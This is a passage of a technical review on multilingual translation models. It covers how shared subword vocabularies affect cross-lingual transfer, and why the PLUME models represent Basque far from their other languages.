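A small shared vocabulary consists mostly of short pieces, many of which occur in several languages. In a larger vocabulary, more of the pieces are long and occur in only one language. If a model transfers knowledge between languages through the tokens they share, a larger vocabulary could weaken that transfer, and languages that share few tokens with the rest would gain least from multilingual training. Experiments with general language models strongly support this idea. In translation models the effect is smaller and sometimes negative, probably because the model also learns from sentence pairs which words correspond.

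### Measuring vocabulary overlap

García Gilabert and colleagues calculate overlap separately for each translation direction, with the same formula as Tan and Monz in *Towards a Better Understanding of Variations in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation Performance* (2023):

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|V_{\text{src}} \cap V_{\text{tgt}}|}{|V_{\text{tgt}}|}$$

Here $V_{\text{src}}$ is the set of tokens that the source language uses and $V_{\text{tgt}}$ is the set that the target language uses. The result is the share of the target language's tokens that also occur in the source language. In the toy text of *the*, *then*, *etxe* (house) and *etxean* (in the house), it falls as the vocabulary grows:

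| Merges | English tokens | Basque tokens | Shared | English to Basque | Basque to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t, h, e, n | e, t, x, a, n | e, t, n | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| 5 | the, n | etxe, a, n | n | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 8 | the, then | etxe, etxean | none | 0 | 0 |

The two directions differ because the languages use different numbers of tokens. In *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens*, Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023) avoid this difference by dividing by the number of tokens that either language uses, which gives 1/4 in both directions after five merges.

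Both formulas count each token once, no matter how often it occurs. Coverage, the share of running text made up of shared tokens, can be quite different. After five merges, *n* accounts for 4 of the 18 English tokens in the toy text and 2 of the 9 Basque ones, so coverage is 22% in each language.

### Spelling, meaning and token identity

The word *actor* and names such as *Batman* have the same spelling and meaning in English and Spanish. The false friend *pie* is also spelled the same in both languages, but means "foot" in Spanish. An ordinary shared tokeniser treats all three words alike, because the same spelling gets the same token and therefore the same embedding.

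Words can also have a common origin without sharing a token. English *music* and Basque *musika* mean the same thing, but they share a token only if the tokeniser happens to split both in the same place, such as after *mus*.

Researchers can vary the subword overlap between languages without changing the text or where the tokeniser splits it. They can give English *pie* and Spanish *pie* different token IDs, so that nothing in the model's input shows that the two are spelled the same. They can also give two words with different spellings the same ID.

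### The case for sharing and the case against

Sharing subwords may help translation because a shared token has one embedding, which training adjusts whenever the token occurs in any language. If the token means the same thing in two languages, the model can use what it learned from one in the other. A familiar token, such as a name, can also help the model interpret the unfamiliar words around it. A language that shares few such tokens with languages that have more text should therefore gain less from them.

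Languages that share a token certainly share its embedding, but it is less certain that this helps translation. Whether what the model learns about the token in one language is useful in another depends on the token having a similar use in both. The argument for sharing subwords also depends on embeddings being the main way that learning transfers between languages. The model's layers are shared by every language too, so it could learn general patterns of grammar, or how to write good English, without any tokens in common.

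Stap and colleagues cite some studies in which greater subword overlap improved translation and others in which it was unimportant for transfer between languages. They trained a model to translate between English and 58 other languages and compared it with models trained on one language pair each. Multilingual training raised the score for translation into English by 16.8 BLEU for Galician but only 3.6 for Tamil. Tamil has its own script, while Galician shares many words and much of its grammar with its larger relatives, Portuguese and Spanish. Because the grammar is similar too, Galician's larger gain needn't come from shared tokens.

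The main objection to sharing is that a token may have different uses in different languages, like the *n* in *etxean* and *then*, so its single embedding has to be a compromise. García Gilabert and colleagues use this to explain why the PLUME models' internal representations of the nine languages were further apart in roughly the first twelve layers with the 32,000-token vocabulary than with the two larger ones. The compromise may do little harm, though, because the model's layers can use the surrounding words to tell a token's uses apart, as they do with the several meanings of English *bank*.

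### Overlap and zero-shot scores in PLUME

For each vocabulary size, García Gilabert and colleagues calculated the correlation between overlap and translation quality across the 56 zero-shot directions:

| Vocabulary | Correlation with BLEU | Correlation with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.351 | 0.593 |
| 128,000 | 0.280 | 0.588 |
| 256,000 | 0.255 | 0.538 |

Translations tended to be better in directions with more subword overlap, most clearly when measured by COMET. The correlation with BLEU may be weaker because BLEU varies between target languages for reasons unrelated to quality. Both correlations weaken as the vocabulary grows, but the decline could easily be due to chance. With 56 directions, the margin of error around a correlation of 0.351 runs from about 0.1 to 0.56, and the directions aren't independent, because they involve only eight languages.

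A bigger problem is that related languages share more tokens and are also easier to translate between for other reasons. Of the 56 directions, 20 are between two Romance languages, such as Portuguese to Italian. These languages inherited much of their vocabulary from Latin, but they also have similar word order and sentence structure. Catalan, which connects all the other languages in the training data, is also a Romance language. The correlation would probably be positive even if sharing tokens had no effect.

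Tan and Monz tried to account for relatedness in a much larger set of languages. Their models learned to translate between English and 40 other languages, eight from each of five families, and they tested all 1,560 zero-shot directions among the 40. They then measured how much of the variation in spBLEU they could predict from several factors, adding them in this order:

| Factors in the prediction | Smaller model | Larger model |
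|---|---|---|
| Quality of translation into and out of English | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus overlap | 63% | 80% |
| The same, plus language family and script | 81% | 82% |

Overlap added about 18 percentage points for both models. But it went into the calculation before family and script, so those points include anything that all three could explain. Script matters especially because languages in different scripts share few tokens beyond numbers, punctuation and the occasional foreign word. The figures show that overlap is a useful predictor, but not that increasing it would improve translation.

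Within each PLUME model, language pairs with more vocabulary overlap did better, but the model with the smallest vocabulary, and so the most overlap, had the worst zero-shot scores. Both findings can hold because the comparisons differ. Language pairs within one model differ mainly in how closely related the languages are, whereas the models cover the same languages but differ in token length and number of parameters. The kind of token shared may also matter. Many of the extra tokens that languages share in a small vocabulary are probably short pieces without a common meaning, like *e*, *t* and *n* in the toy text, while the tokens still shared in a large vocabulary are more likely to be names and related words.

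In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on short and long shared pieces. They trained language models on text in its usual spelling, on text converted to Latin letters, and on the same Latin text with every letter shifted along the alphabet by a different number of places for each language. After the shift, the languages still share letters but have few meaningful pieces in common. They then adapted the models to new languages.

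For models first trained on related languages in the Latin alphabet, the average score for finding names in 20 new languages was 66.1 with the usual spelling, 68.2 with shifted letters and 72.7 with ordinary Latin letters, so most of the gain came from meaningful subwords. For labelling parts of speech, the scores were 77.6, 88.0 and 88.5, so almost all of the gain came from familiar letters.

### Language models with and without shared tokens

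*False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of overlap itself. The researchers trained small language models on English and one other language, using six language pairs and four versions of the vocabulary for each. In one version, the two languages shared every token they had in common. In another, they shared none, because each token of the second language had a new number. For the other two, the researchers used an existing multilingual model to rank the common tokens by how similar their meanings were in the two languages, then shared only the more similar half or only the less similar half.

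All four versions cut the text in the same places. After this training, they taught each model, with English examples only, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested it in the second language, where guessing would be right 33% of the time:

| Second language | All shared | More similar half | Less similar half | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
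| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

Without shared tokens, the models could hardly apply what they had learned in English. Any sharing helped, but for languages distant from English, the half of the shared tokens with more similar meanings helped more than the other half, even though it made up only 10–20% of the text and the other half made up as much as 80%.

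The experiment also confirms that sharing tokens can blur their embeddings. For the four distant languages, when the models shared only the less similar half of the common tokens, they represented those tokens as more alike across the two languages than words that did have similar meanings. Sharing that half was still better than sharing nothing. Sharing did no consistent harm in English either, where accuracy with all common tokens shared was within about two points of accuracy with none shared.

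Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed every difference between languages except the tokens. They trained language models on two copies of English. The second copy had the same words and the same cuts, but each of its tokens had a different number. Into the training text they inserted 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictional company sells, with some facts appearing more often in one copy than in the other. They then tested the models on the facts and fitted the equation

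$$a_1 = c + \beta_1 N_1 + \beta_2 N_2$$

where $a_1$ is the accuracy on a fact in the first copy, $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each copy, and $c$ is a constant. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ measures how much it helps to read a fact in the other copy, compared with reading it in the same one. They averaged the ratio over both directions and expressed it as a percentage.

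With entirely separate tokens, the score was −2.6%, which amounts to zero once measurement error is allowed for. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better than one with 360 million. The models had learned the same language twice without connecting the copies. Gaber and colleagues then let the copies share some of their tokens:

| Share of running text covered | Share of vocabulary in common | Transfer score |
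|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 0.1% | −1.3% |
| 29.0% | 0.5% | 43.1% |
| 47.0% | 8%, less frequent tokens | 51.7% |
| 50.1% | 2% | 59.9% |
| 69.1% | 8%, most frequent tokens | 66.9% |
| 96.1% | 64% | 89.0% |

Coverage of the text mattered more than the number of shared tokens. Sharing 2% of the vocabulary worked better than sharing 8% made up of less frequent tokens, because the 2% covered slightly more of the text. PLUME's formula would rank these two cases in the opposite order. The choice of formula may matter less in practice, since Stap and colleagues got similar results when they weighted tokens by frequency.

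The meaning of the shared tokens also mattered. When the two copies used the same tokens but each token stood for a different piece of English in each, the score was again −2.6%. In a model of English and Arabic, replacing each Arabic word with the tokens of an English translation raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%, while replacing it with a random word from the same dictionary raised it only to 3.0%. Even with well-matched tokens, most of what the model learned in one language was of little use in the other. Using two copies of English isolates the effect of separate tokens, but real languages have other barriers to transfer.

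A few shared tokens may be enough for grammar to transfer between languages. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, also used two copies of English, and only the first contained sentences that reveal which noun a verb agrees with. Those sentences improved accuracy in the second copy by 5.5 percentage points with all tokens shared, 5.8 with 1,000 shared and 0.8 with none. The researchers froze the model's layers before training on the second copy, so only the embeddings could adapt. This probably makes shared tokens more important than in ordinary training.

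### Why translation models depend less on shared tokens

All these experiments tested language models, which learn mostly from separate texts in each language. Shared tokens may be the only direct evidence such a model has that two words correspond. A translation model learns from sentence pairs, so it has to connect English *house* with Basque *etxe* whether or not they share a token.

Gheini and May (2019), in *A Universal Parent Model for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation Transfer*, tested whether shared subwords help translation between related languages and English, using 60,000 Romanian–English sentence pairs and 2 million French–English ones. In one version, they replaced the letters of the French text with Chinese characters so that it shared no subwords with Romanian. A model trained on Romanian alone scored 24.9 BLEU into English. Training on both languages and then continuing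 on Romanian raised this to 27.8 with ordinary French and 27.4 with the altered French. Almost nine-tenths of the gain remained without shared subwords. Gheini and May take the remaining difference as evidence that shared subwords help, but 0.35 points is small enough to be due to chance.

Sharing can even do harm when the model writes. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied translations that come out in the wrong language. They trained encoder-decoder models on sentence pairs between English and ten other languages and tested the 90 zero-shot directions among the ten. They compared an ordinary shared vocabulary with one in which each language had its own copy of every token:

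| Vocabulary | Output in the wrong language | Zero-shot BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 29% | 10.2 |
| Separate for writing only | 5% | 12.4 |
| Separate for reading and writing | 84% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 language-specific tokens, for writing only | 8% | 12.1 |

With separate output tokens for each language, the model translated into the right language far more often, probably because each token now belonged to one language. Scores on supervised language pairs hardly changed. Full separation made the model much larger, so Chen and colleagues also tried splitting only the tokens that two languages both used often. French *la*, for example, got its own token. This brought most of the benefit without enlarging the model.

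Separating the input tokens as well reduced the score to 2.1. In training, every non-English input was paired with an English translation. Chen and colleagues think that, with no tokens in common, the model learned to associate each input language with an output language and ignored the tag that named the target. The score therefore mostly reflects output in the wrong language and is weak evidence about whether shared tokens help the model understand a sentence.

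Separate output tokens also helped less when the model was trained directly on the zero-shot directions. After Chen and colleagues added machine-translated sentence pairs for all 90 directions, the shared vocabulary scored 16.4 BLEU and the partly separated one 16.8. PLUME's larger vocabularies improved its zero-shot scores, possibly in part because languages shared fewer output tokens, but its three models differed in too many other ways to tell.

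Deliberately increasing overlap has not worked well either. Meyer and Buys (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Subwords and Cross-Lingual Transfer in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate from English into Siswati, a Bantu language of southern Africa, and one other language. Siswati had 166,000 sentence pairs and the other language 1.6 million. They compared ordinary BPE with a version that favours tokens common to both languages, and with a unigram tokeniser that splits the same word in different ways during training. The scores are in chrF++:

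| Trained together | Target | BPE | BPE favouring overlap | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siswati and isiXhosa | Siswati | 33.4 | 31.1 | 35.1 |
| | isiXhosa | 46.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| Siswati and Afrikaans | Siswati | 28.2 | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| | Afrikaans | 60.9 | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| Siswati and Setswana | Siswati | 22.5 | 18.8 | 27.5 |
| | Setswana | 31.3 | 26.4 | 34.7 |

Favouring overlap lowered the score in all six cases. One likely reason is that a token chosen because two languages share it may suit neither well. The unigram method did best throughout, perhaps because training on several splits of a word makes the model less dependent on any one split. When Meyer and Buys instead trained a model on one language and then adapted it to another, BPE transferred best, so the right method also depends on how the model is trained.

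Siswati benefited most from isiXhosa, a close relative. But it did worse alongside Setswana, also a Bantu language, than alongside Afrikaans, which is unrelated. Meyer and Buys attribute this to spelling conventions. "Thank you" is written as one word in Siswati, *Ngiyabonga*, and as three in Setswana, *Ke a leboga*. The tokeniser splits text at spaces first, so languages with similar grammar can end up with very different tokens. Only three partner languages were compared, so there could be other causes, such as differences in the quality of the training text.

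## Why Basque sits apart inside a translation model

In all three PLUME models, the internal representations of Basque were the furthest from those of the other languages. García Gilabert and colleagues say this distance "could explain" why the models translate Basque less well, but they did not test this. Poor coverage of Basque by the tokeniser is one of the less likely reasons for the distance.

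### A language without relatives

People speak Basque around the western end of the Pyrenees, in Spain and France. They write it in the Latin alphabet and have borrowed many words from neighbouring languages. Basque has no known living relative, while the other eight PLUME languages are all Indo-European. Some linguists have recently proposed that Basque and Indo-European share a distant ancestor, but *From Isolates to Families* (2025) notes that no such proposal is widely accepted. The paper describes neural networks that classify languages by family. One version linked Basque to Indo-European and another to Sino-Tibetan, the family that includes Chinese.

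The Basque for "Mikel has seen the house" is *Mikelek etxea ikusi du*, literally "Mikel house-the seen has". The verb comes last, the ending *-ek* marks Mikel as the one who did the seeing, and *-a* means "the". A word can also take several endings in a row, as in *medikuarenera* (to the doctor).

Word order matters in a decoder-only model because each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it. The vector for "house" in the English sentence can draw on "seen", but the vector for *etxea* in the Basque one can't draw on the verb, which comes later. Basque vectors could therefore vary differently from English ones even if the model handled both sentences equally well.

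### Measuring the distance between two languages

A language subspace consists of the directions in which a model's vectors vary when it processes one language. García Gilabert and colleagues took the first 300 sentences of the FLORES-200 test set, which have the same meaning in all nine languages. They put each sentence into eight prompts, one for each target language, which made 2,400 prompts per source language. They then did the following for every layer of the model:

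1. They collected the vector of each token, a list of 2,048 numbers.
2. They subtracted the language's average vector from each one, so that the vectors were centred on zero.
3. They found the directions in which the centred vectors varied, and by how much, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
4. They calculated a distance between the results for each pair of languages.

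The distance comes from Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, who used it to compare 88 languages in XLM-R, a general language model. If the rows of $X_A$ are the $n$ centred vectors of language $A$, this matrix describes their spread:

$$K_A = \frac{X_A^T X_A}{n-1}$$

The distance between languages $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A,B) = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln \lambda_i)^2}$$

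where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K_A^{-1}K_B$. If both languages vary along the same axes, each $\lambda_i$ is simply the variance of $B$ along one axis divided by the variance of $A$ along it. A ratio of 1 adds nothing to the distance. Ratios of 4 and 1/4 add the same amount, because their logarithms differ only in sign.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers each, and those of language $A$ have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The table compares $A$ with four other possible languages:

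| Language $B$ | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Ratios | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern, centre moved 10 units away | 4 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Same pattern, turned by 90 degrees | 1 | 4 | 1/4 and 4 | 1.96 |
| Same pattern, twice as large | 16 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 1.96 |
| Same pattern, twice as tall only | 4 | 4 | 1 and 4 | 1.39 |

In the first row, the two languages don't overlap at all, yet their distance is zero. The measure compares the shape, size and orientation of each language's spread, not how far apart the centres are. Chang and colleagues state this, and the subtraction in step 2 has the same effect. PLUME's result therefore means that Basque vectors vary in an unusual way around their own average, not that they lie in a remote part of the model's internal space.

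The PLUME distance leaves out differences between the languages' centres, which may matter more. Chang and colleagues found that, once they removed these differences, the subspaces of different languages were similar in the middle layers of XLM-R. The differences between centres also helped determine which language the model produced. When the researchers shifted one language's vectors to another's centre and confined them to the other's subspace, the share of predicted tokens in the second language rose from 10% to 47%.

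The formula also gives every direction the same weight because only the ratio counts, so a direction in which the vectors hardly vary can add as much to the distance as one that accounts for most of the variation. Chance affects directions with little variation most, so a reliable result needs many vectors. Chang and colleagues used about 262,000 vectors of 768 numbers each for nearly every language they studied.

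PLUME's sample was much smaller. A decoder-only model reads from left to right, so the source sentence has the same vectors in all eight prompts, which differ only in the target tag after it. At about 20 words per sentence, 300 sentences give roughly 10,000 different vectors, each with 2,048 numbers. Two samples of that size from the same language would also be some distance apart. García Gilabert and colleagues don't report that distance, so it is hard to tell how much of any one figure is noise. Basque's position is more reliable than the exact distances because it was the same in three separately trained models.

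### How the distances change through the layers

The average distance over all language pairs fell by 5% between the embedding table and the first layer and by another 7% in the second. It stayed nearly level through the middle of the network. About two-thirds of the way through, it dropped by 9% from one layer to the next and continued to fall until the second-last layer. It rose by 23% in the last layer.

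The rise at the end is unsurprising because the last layer prepares the choice of the next token. PLUME is trained to predict the words of the source sentence as well as its translation, so the vectors in that layer have to distinguish a likely Basque word from a likely French one. Chang and colleagues likewise describe the input and the final prediction as the parts of a language model most tied to a particular language, with the middle layers more alike across languages.

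García Gilabert and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the vectors. Tokens from different languages stayed mixed until the last layer, where they separated by source language. Unlike the distance, these maps depend on where the vectors lie as well as how they spread. But the full set of maps covers only one sentence in each language. Reducing 2,048 dimensions to two also distorts the distances between points.

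Basque's distance from the other languages also depends on which languages are in the set. Six of the nine are Romance languages, so each of those has five relatives that lower its average distance, and English and German are related to each other. Basque has no relative in the set, so it would have the highest average even if the model only reflected ordinary similarities between languages. It might not stand out in a set that included Turkish, Hungarian and Finnish, which also stack endings.

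### Where PLUME translates Basque badly

Basque scores differ greatly between the two directions of translation. The table gives BLEU scores on FLORES-200, with the largest NLLB model for comparison. The last two rows are averages over seven zero-shot directions. The NTREX scores between Catalan and Basque are unreliable because the published tables appear to list them beside the wrong systems.

| Direction | PLUME, 32,000 tokens | PLUME, 128,000 | PLUME, 256,000 | NLLB |
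|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan to Basque | 14.38 | 14.88 | 14.97 | 13.13 |
| Basque to Catalan | 22.92 | 24.33 | 24.02 | 26.70 |
| Seven other languages to Basque | 11.83 | 11.18 | 12.26 | 11.14 |
| Basque to seven other languages | 15.30 | 18.17 | 18.27 | 25.70 |

PLUME matches or beats NLLB when translating into Basque, even in directions for which only NLLB had translated sentences to train on. When translating from Basque into the seven other languages, it is 7 to 10 points behind, whereas the average zero-shot gap for the other source languages is only 4 to 5 points. PLUME's difficulty is therefore mainly with Basque as a source language. The distances fit this pattern, since they come from prompts for translating from Basque.

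Scores for translation into English can be compared directly across source languages because all the translations have the same reference. With the 32,000-token vocabulary, Basque scored 0.79 on COMET and the other languages scored between 0.84 and 0.87. With 256,000 tokens, Basque scored 0.82 and the others between 0.85 and 0.88. Basque was last both times, but its gap to the next-lowest score was 0.03 with the larger vocabulary, compared with 0.05 with the smaller one.

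The larger vocabulary helped Basque more than any other source language. All seven zero-shot directions out of Basque improved by 2.3 to 4.6 BLEU points between the smallest and largest vocabularies. They are one-eighth of the zero-shot directions but account for almost a third of the total zero-shot gain. Nearly all of their improvement came with the first increase, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Translation out of Basque improved substantially even though Basque was still the most distant language afterwards.

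### What happens without the source-language tag

When García Gilabert and colleagues removed the source-language tag, the losses differed widely between languages. They put a second copy of the marker that starts every prompt in its place, so the other tokens kept their positions. The table shows the change in BLEU for translation out of each language:

| Source language | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
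|---|---|---|---|
| English | −19.8% | −25.5% | −20.0% |
| French | −13.2% | −19.9% | −17.6% |
| Basque | −16.7% | −11.0% | −13.2% |
| Italian | −6.6% | −10.8% | −5.0% |
| Portuguese | −8.1% | −6.0% | −5.5% |
| German | −7.5% | −2.7% | −6.7% |
| Galician | −6.5% | −4.2% | −4.9% |
| Catalan | −1.8% | −0.5% | −0.8% |
| Spanish | −0.4% | +0.2% | −0.3% |

They suggest that the tag matters most for languages that are less related to Catalan or had less training data. Basque fits both descriptions, but French is closely related to Catalan, and English had the second-largest number of ordinary sentence pairs. Galician had the fewest words of training text and lost little.

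The losses don't match the distances either, since English lost more than Basque at every size. If the tag only helped the model recognise the language, Basque should hardly need it, because its words look so unlike those of the other languages. This test shows that Basque translation depends on the tag, but not that this dependence is related to Basque's unusual subspace.

### Whether the tokeniser neglected Basque

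PLUME oversampled Basque when training its tokenisers, so that Basque made up a fifth of the text. The Romance languages share many word pieces, so each needs a smaller share of the text. Even so, a shortage of Basque text in the tokeniser's training is a weak explanation for Basque's distance from the other languages, especially as it remained the furthest when the vocabulary was eight times as large.

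Even with enough training text, the tokens may not suit the language. The large gain when the vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens suggests that the smallest vocabulary split Basque words into pieces too small for the model to process well, although the extra parameters may also have helped. A tokeniser can also have many Basque entries and still split words in places that don't match their stems and endings.

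Salamandra is a later family of general language models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which also built PLUME. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) compares the fertility of the models' 256,000-token vocabulary in ten languages, including Basque, with that of a 50,000-token tokeniser trained on each language alone. The same check would help with PLUME, whose developers plotted fertility for Basque but did not compare it with a Basque-only tokeniser.

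### Basque and Galician with the same amount of text

Galician is the best comparison for Basque because the two had almost the same amount of training text. In this table, ordinary pairs are translations from existing collections, while synthetic pairs are those in which a machine produced the Catalan side. The scores are averages for translation into the six languages that are zero-shot targets for both: German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

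| | Basque | Galician |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the sentence pairs | 810 million | 795 million |
| All sentence pairs | 20.1 million | 19.1 million |
| Synthetic share of the pairs | 90% | 60% |
| Ordinary pairs | 2.1 million | 7.7 million |
| Close relatives among the nine languages | None | Five |
| BLEU, PLUME with 32,000 tokens | 15.2 | 27.0 |
| BLEU, PLUME with 256,000 tokens | 18.2 | 27.6 |
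| BLEU, NLLB | 25.8 | 33.0 |

Galician scores well above Basque, so the total amount of text doesn't explain the gap between them. The larger vocabulary narrowed the gap by about a fifth, from 11.8 points to 9.3. NLLB uses different training text and a different tokeniser but still has a gap of 7.2 points on the same sentences, so part of the gap is not specific to PLUME. Four of the six target languages are Romance, which would help Galician in any model.

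The type of text could explain some of the rest. Basque had the fewest ordinary pairs of any language in PLUME, little more than a quarter of Galician's. The Basque sentences in the synthetic pairs were not machine-translated, so the models still had plenty of normal Basque from which to learn to write the language. But if the machine mistranslated a Basque sentence, PLUME learned to connect it with the wrong meaning. Such mistakes were probably more common for Basque than for Galician, which is much easier to translate into Catalan. This would fit PLUME's results, which are fairly good for translation into Basque but poor for translation out of it.

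A high share of synthetic text can't fully explain why Basque is so distant. Synthetic text made up 94% of the pairs for German and 91% for Italian, and neither was as distant as Basque. But both also had at least 12 million ordinary pairs, so Basque may be distant because it had too few ordinary pairs rather than too many synthetic ones.

Wider comparisons support both data and relatedness as causes. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of large language models, reports a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality in 29 target languages and the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Maltese did better than its small share would suggest. The paper attributes this partly to the carefully prepared translations available in Maltese as an official EU language, so the kind of text seems to matter as well as the amount.

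*Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that differences in sentence structure and ancestry are also among the best predictors of translation quality. According to *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), language pairs from the same family scored 6.0 BLEU points higher than pairs from different families in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and 4.0 points higher in models with more than 30 billion. PLUME has about 2 billion parameters, so it belongs to the first group. But the second study did not adjust for the amount of training text, and languages with a lot of text are often related. In PLUME, Basque has the fewest ordinary pairs and no relatives, so its results can't separate the effects of these two factors.

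### Basque in other translation models

Basque's position was different in an earlier translation model. *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) lists the five languages whose representations were most similar to those of Basque in a Google model of 103 languages with 64,000 shared tokens. In the embedding table, these were Indonesian, Javanese, Portuguese, Frisian and Norwegian, starting with the closest. In the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, they were Portuguese, Spanish, Galician, Italian and Bosnian.

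The first list has no obvious logic. The second begins with four languages spoken fairly near the Basque Country, though French is missing. The researchers attribute this to borrowed words or other influence between neighbours. Processing the text apparently brought out features that Basque shares with nearby languages despite their separate origins.

For their measure, SVCCA, they took about 3,000 sentences with the same meaning in every language, averaged the token vectors of each sentence, and tested how well the averages for one language could predict those for another. In the two-dimensional example, all four variants of language $B$ would count as perfectly similar to $A$ under SVCCA if their points stood for the same sentences, because each is a simple transformation of $A$. The PLUME distance, by contrast, was zero for only one of them.

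The two results are compatible, because even an isolated language has a nearest neighbour, and the lists don't show how similar Basque and Portuguese were. In PLUME too, Basque might be closest to Spanish or Portuguese and still be further from the group than any other language. In both models, the languages became more alike between the input and the later layers, except in PLUME's last layer.

A language can have unrelated neighbours in the embedding table even when the model covers its relatives. Yiddish is a Germanic language, but its five nearest neighbours there were Lao, German, Thai, Hmong and Korean. By the top of the encoder, the nearest three were German, Norwegian and Danish. Kudugunta and colleagues found such noise mostly in languages with little training text. The Hebrew alphabet used for Yiddish may also have contributed, but Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest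 neighbours even in the embedding table, although they used different alphabets in that data.

Another study measured how much Basque gains from other languages when it has very little text of its own. Oncevay, Haddow and Birch (2020), in *Bridging Linguistic Typology and Multilingual Machine Translation with Multi-View Language Representations*, used translated TED talks in 53 languages, with only about 5,000 Basque–English pairs. They trained models to translate into English from one language alone, from all 53 and from smaller groups. The table shows the five languages with about 5,000 pairs each:

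| Language | Relatives in the data | BLEU alone | BLEU with all 53 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | Croatian, Serbian and others | 4.2 | 26.6 | 22.4 |
| Malay | Indonesian | 4.1 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| Basque | None | 2.2 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Urdu | Hindi and others | 3.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Azerbaijani | Turkish and others | 2.8 | 8.1 | 5.3 |

Bosnian and Malay gained at least about twice as much as Basque, probably because there was a lot of text in very similar languages. But Azerbaijani gained less than Basque even though its close relative Turkish had 179,000 pairs, so having a related language doesn't guarantee a larger gain.

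One of the smaller groups put Basque with Arabic and Hebrew. Oncevay and colleagues formed it by combining a database of grammatical features with language representations from another translation model. Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is related to Basque or uses its alphabet. Basque still scored 10.1, achieving almost nine-tenths of the gain from training on all 53 languages. Much of the benefit probably came from learning to write English from the 419,000 extra sentence pairs. Other ways of grouping the languages gave Basque scores from 3.9 to 10.9, so the choice of languages to group with Basque mattered even when none was related to it.

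### Cause, symptom or harmless difference

The distance between Basque and the other languages might contribute to poor translation. If Basque vectors vary in directions in which other languages' vectors seldom vary, the later layers may not use them well, especially in zero-shot translation. PLUME's large deficit when translating out of Basque fits this explanation.

Separate representations could also take up space that the model needs for meaning. Verma, Murray and Duh (2023), in *Exploring Geometric Representational Disparities Between Multilingual and Bilingual Translation Models*, compared models that translate from English into two languages with models that translate into only one. In the part of the model that writes the translation, the vectors usually spread less evenly over the available dimensions when there were two target languages. The paper attributes this mainly to the vectors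 carrying information about which language to write.

Verma and colleagues show that less even use of the dimensions can accompany worse, equal or better translation. With 41 million sentence pairs per language, the evenness score for Chinese fell from 0.142 in the single-language model to 0.106 in the shared one, and BLEU fell from 36.0 to 34.5. The score for Russian also fell, but its BLEU stayed at 23.7. With only 149,000 pairs, the score for German fell from 0.233 to 0.171, while BLEU rose from 15.3 to 18.0. They studied the output side of the model, whereas PLUME's difficulty is mostly in translating from Basque.

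A shortage of accurate Basque translations in PLUME's training data could instead explain both the distance and the poor translations. In that case, bringing the subspaces closer together would help little unless the model also learned more Basque. When Kudugunta and colleagues continued training their model on a single language pair, the languages whose representations changed most also lost the most BLEU. The extra training could have caused both changes, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

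A third possibility is that the distance does no harm. Basque has many case endings and puts the verb last, so its vectors may need to vary differently to hold the same information. A model could also stretch its Basque vectors in one direction and reverse the stretch in the next layer, which would change the measured distance without changing the translation. Translation from Basque improved greatly with the 128,000-token vocabulary while Basque remained the most distant language, which fits this explanation. But the improvement would also fit the other two if Basque's distance shrank, and García Gilabert and colleagues report its position without giving the distances.

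An experiment could separate the three. Researchers could continue training the finished 256,000-token model in four versions, with the same number of steps:

| Version | Change during the extra training |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A penalty for the distance between Basque and the other languages |
| C | The same kind of penalty for Galician |
| D | Accurate human translations in place of many synthetic Basque–Catalan pairs |

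If the distance causes poor translation, version B should translate from Basque better than both A and C, where C controls for any general benefit from the penalty. If B brings Basque closer without improving its translations, the distance is probably not the cause. Version D would then help to show whether the distance is a symptom or a harmless difference. If it is a symptom, better Basque data should both improve translation and reduce the distance, whereas if it is harmless, translation could improve while the distance stayed the same.

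A lower score in version B would be harder to interpret, because the penalty might remove information about Basque endings that the model needs. The researchers should therefore try several penalty strengths and measure the distance between centres as well as between subspaces. They would also need to repeat each version from several random starting points and compare different samples of the same language, to see how much the distance could change by chance.

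## Separating the effect of tokenisation from data and grammar

Tokenisers tend to split words into more pieces in the languages that models translate badly. The extra splitting may not be the cause, because many of these languages also have little training text and build long words out of several parts. Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, would probably be correlated with translation quality even if extra tokens did no harm.

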